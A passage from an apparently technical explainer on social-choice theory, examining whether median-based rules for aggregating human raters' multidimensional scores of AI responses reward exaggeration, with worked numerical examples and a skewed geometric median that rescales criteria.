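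Another option is to draw the axes at random. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) studies this rule, which is strategyproof for every orientation drawn because the draw doesn't depend on the reports. Song credits Barak with showing that the rule's expected total distance is at most 4/π (about 1.27) times the minimum, whereas the worst-case factor for fixed axes is √2 (about 1.41). But with a single draw, the developer still has to use one basis.

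Axes computed from the raters' reports, such as those used for whitening, lack this protection because a rater may be able to gain by shifting the axes.

### Why the geometric and Tukey medians reward exaggeration

The geometric median has no preferred axes, so by Kim and Roush's theorem it can't be strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three raters, one of them so far to the right that her pull is always horizontal. A second rater can then move the median only along a straight line. If she reports honestly, the median lands where the path to her ideal point meets that line at 60 degrees, but the closest point on the line is where the path is perpendicular to it. Lying can therefore reduce her distance by a factor of up to 1/sin 60°, or about 1.15.

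For the three vectors used earlier, the gains from misreporting are much smaller. Rater 3 does best by reporting (9, 6.67) instead of (9, 6), which moves the geometric median from (5.37, 4.55) to (5.28, 4.96). The median's distance from her true scores falls by only 1.1%. But if the vectors are scores for response A, this small shift raises A's total from 9.92 to 10.24, which is enough to beat the rival's 10.

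No fixed factor bounds how much a rater can gain by misreporting in all cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with panels that disagree almost entirely along one line, which they call a polarised dimension. A rater then does best to exaggerate along that line. If everyone does so, the reports become even more polarised and the incentive to exaggerate grows, so the other dimensions may hardly count. However, the largest gains require a rater's ideal to be in a very precise place, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider strong incentives unlikely in practice.

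They also prove a bound for large panels drawn from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. It depends on how strongly the panel resists small movements of the median in different directions. If the greatest resistance is Λ times the smallest, lying can reduce a rater's distance by a factor of at most about

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ)

The paper states the formula as exact in two dimensions, and Kantorovich's inequality extends it to any number of dimensions. The factor is 1 when resistance is equal in all directions, 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100. In a simulation with 500,000 reports from two-dimensional normal distributions, raters who shared a false report had 1% of the voting power. The gains were larger when the distribution was more stretched.

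The Tukey median isn't strategyproof either. Jia proves that, in any number of dimensions, a strategyproof rule that follows a unanimous panel must be continuous, and the Tukey median is not. With two or more criteria, every affine equivariant rule that treats raters alike follows a unanimous panel. The mean is the only continuous one, and it isn't strategyproof because a single rater can move it anywhere. So a rule that treats raters alike can't be strategyproof in this sense if its reward function never depends on the feature basis. If no single rater may move the result without limit, requiring equivariance under rotations alone is enough to rule out strategyproofness, because Jia's strategyproof rules then all have fixed axes.

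### Choosing a scale to discourage exaggeration

El-Mhamdi and colleagues respond by choosing the scale deliberately, aiming to give raters less influence along polarised dimensions and more along the others. Their skewed geometric median multiplies every vector by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median, and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹. If Σ is diagonal with entries s and 1, multiplying by Σ is the same as rescaling by the unit factor s.

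In a group of 100 raters polarised on helpfulness, 45 give (2, 5), 45 give (8, 5), 5 give (5, 2) and 5 give (5, 8). Their pulls cancel in pairs at (5, 5), so the geometric median is (5, 5) in any units. The scale affects only what an additional rater can do. If she moves the median slightly in helpfulness, the pulls of the 90 raters at (2, 5) and (8, 5) still cancel, and only the other 10 raters pull back. If she moves it in harmlessness, those 90 pull back. Resistance is therefore nine times as strong on harmlessness, and the formula gives a possible gain factor of 1.67.

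Multiplying helpfulness by s multiplies the resistance to changes in helpfulness by s² and divides the resistance to changes in harmlessness by s. The two resistances are equal when s³ = 9, or s ≈ 2.08. At that scale, an additional rater who cares equally about both criteria has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. Stretching helpfulness, the polarised criterion, before taking the median therefore discourages exaggeration. Dividing by standard deviations shrinks it instead, setting s to 1/3. This makes resistance 243 times as strong on harmlessness as on helpfulness and raises the possible gain factor to 7.8.

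The right scale also depends on what raters care about. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a rater's priorities by a matrix S and measure her distance after multiplying by S. By their formula, honesty is best in the large-panel limit when the matrix of resistances is a multiple of S². (They print S^(1/2), but their worked example agrees with S².) For a rater who cares twice as much about a point of helpfulness as about a point of harmlessness, resistance must be four times as strong on helpfulness as on harmlessness, which requires s = 3.30 for the 100-rater panel. No single scale suits both this rater and one who cares equally about the two criteria.

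El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable Σ always exists, whether it is unique apart from its overall size, and how to compute it. Stretching a criterion also has a drawback in small panels. In the three-rater example, setting s to 2.08, which suits the 100-rater panel, puts the geometric median almost exactly at rater 2's vector, (5, 2), so rater 2, who is in the middle on helpfulness, also determines harmlessness.
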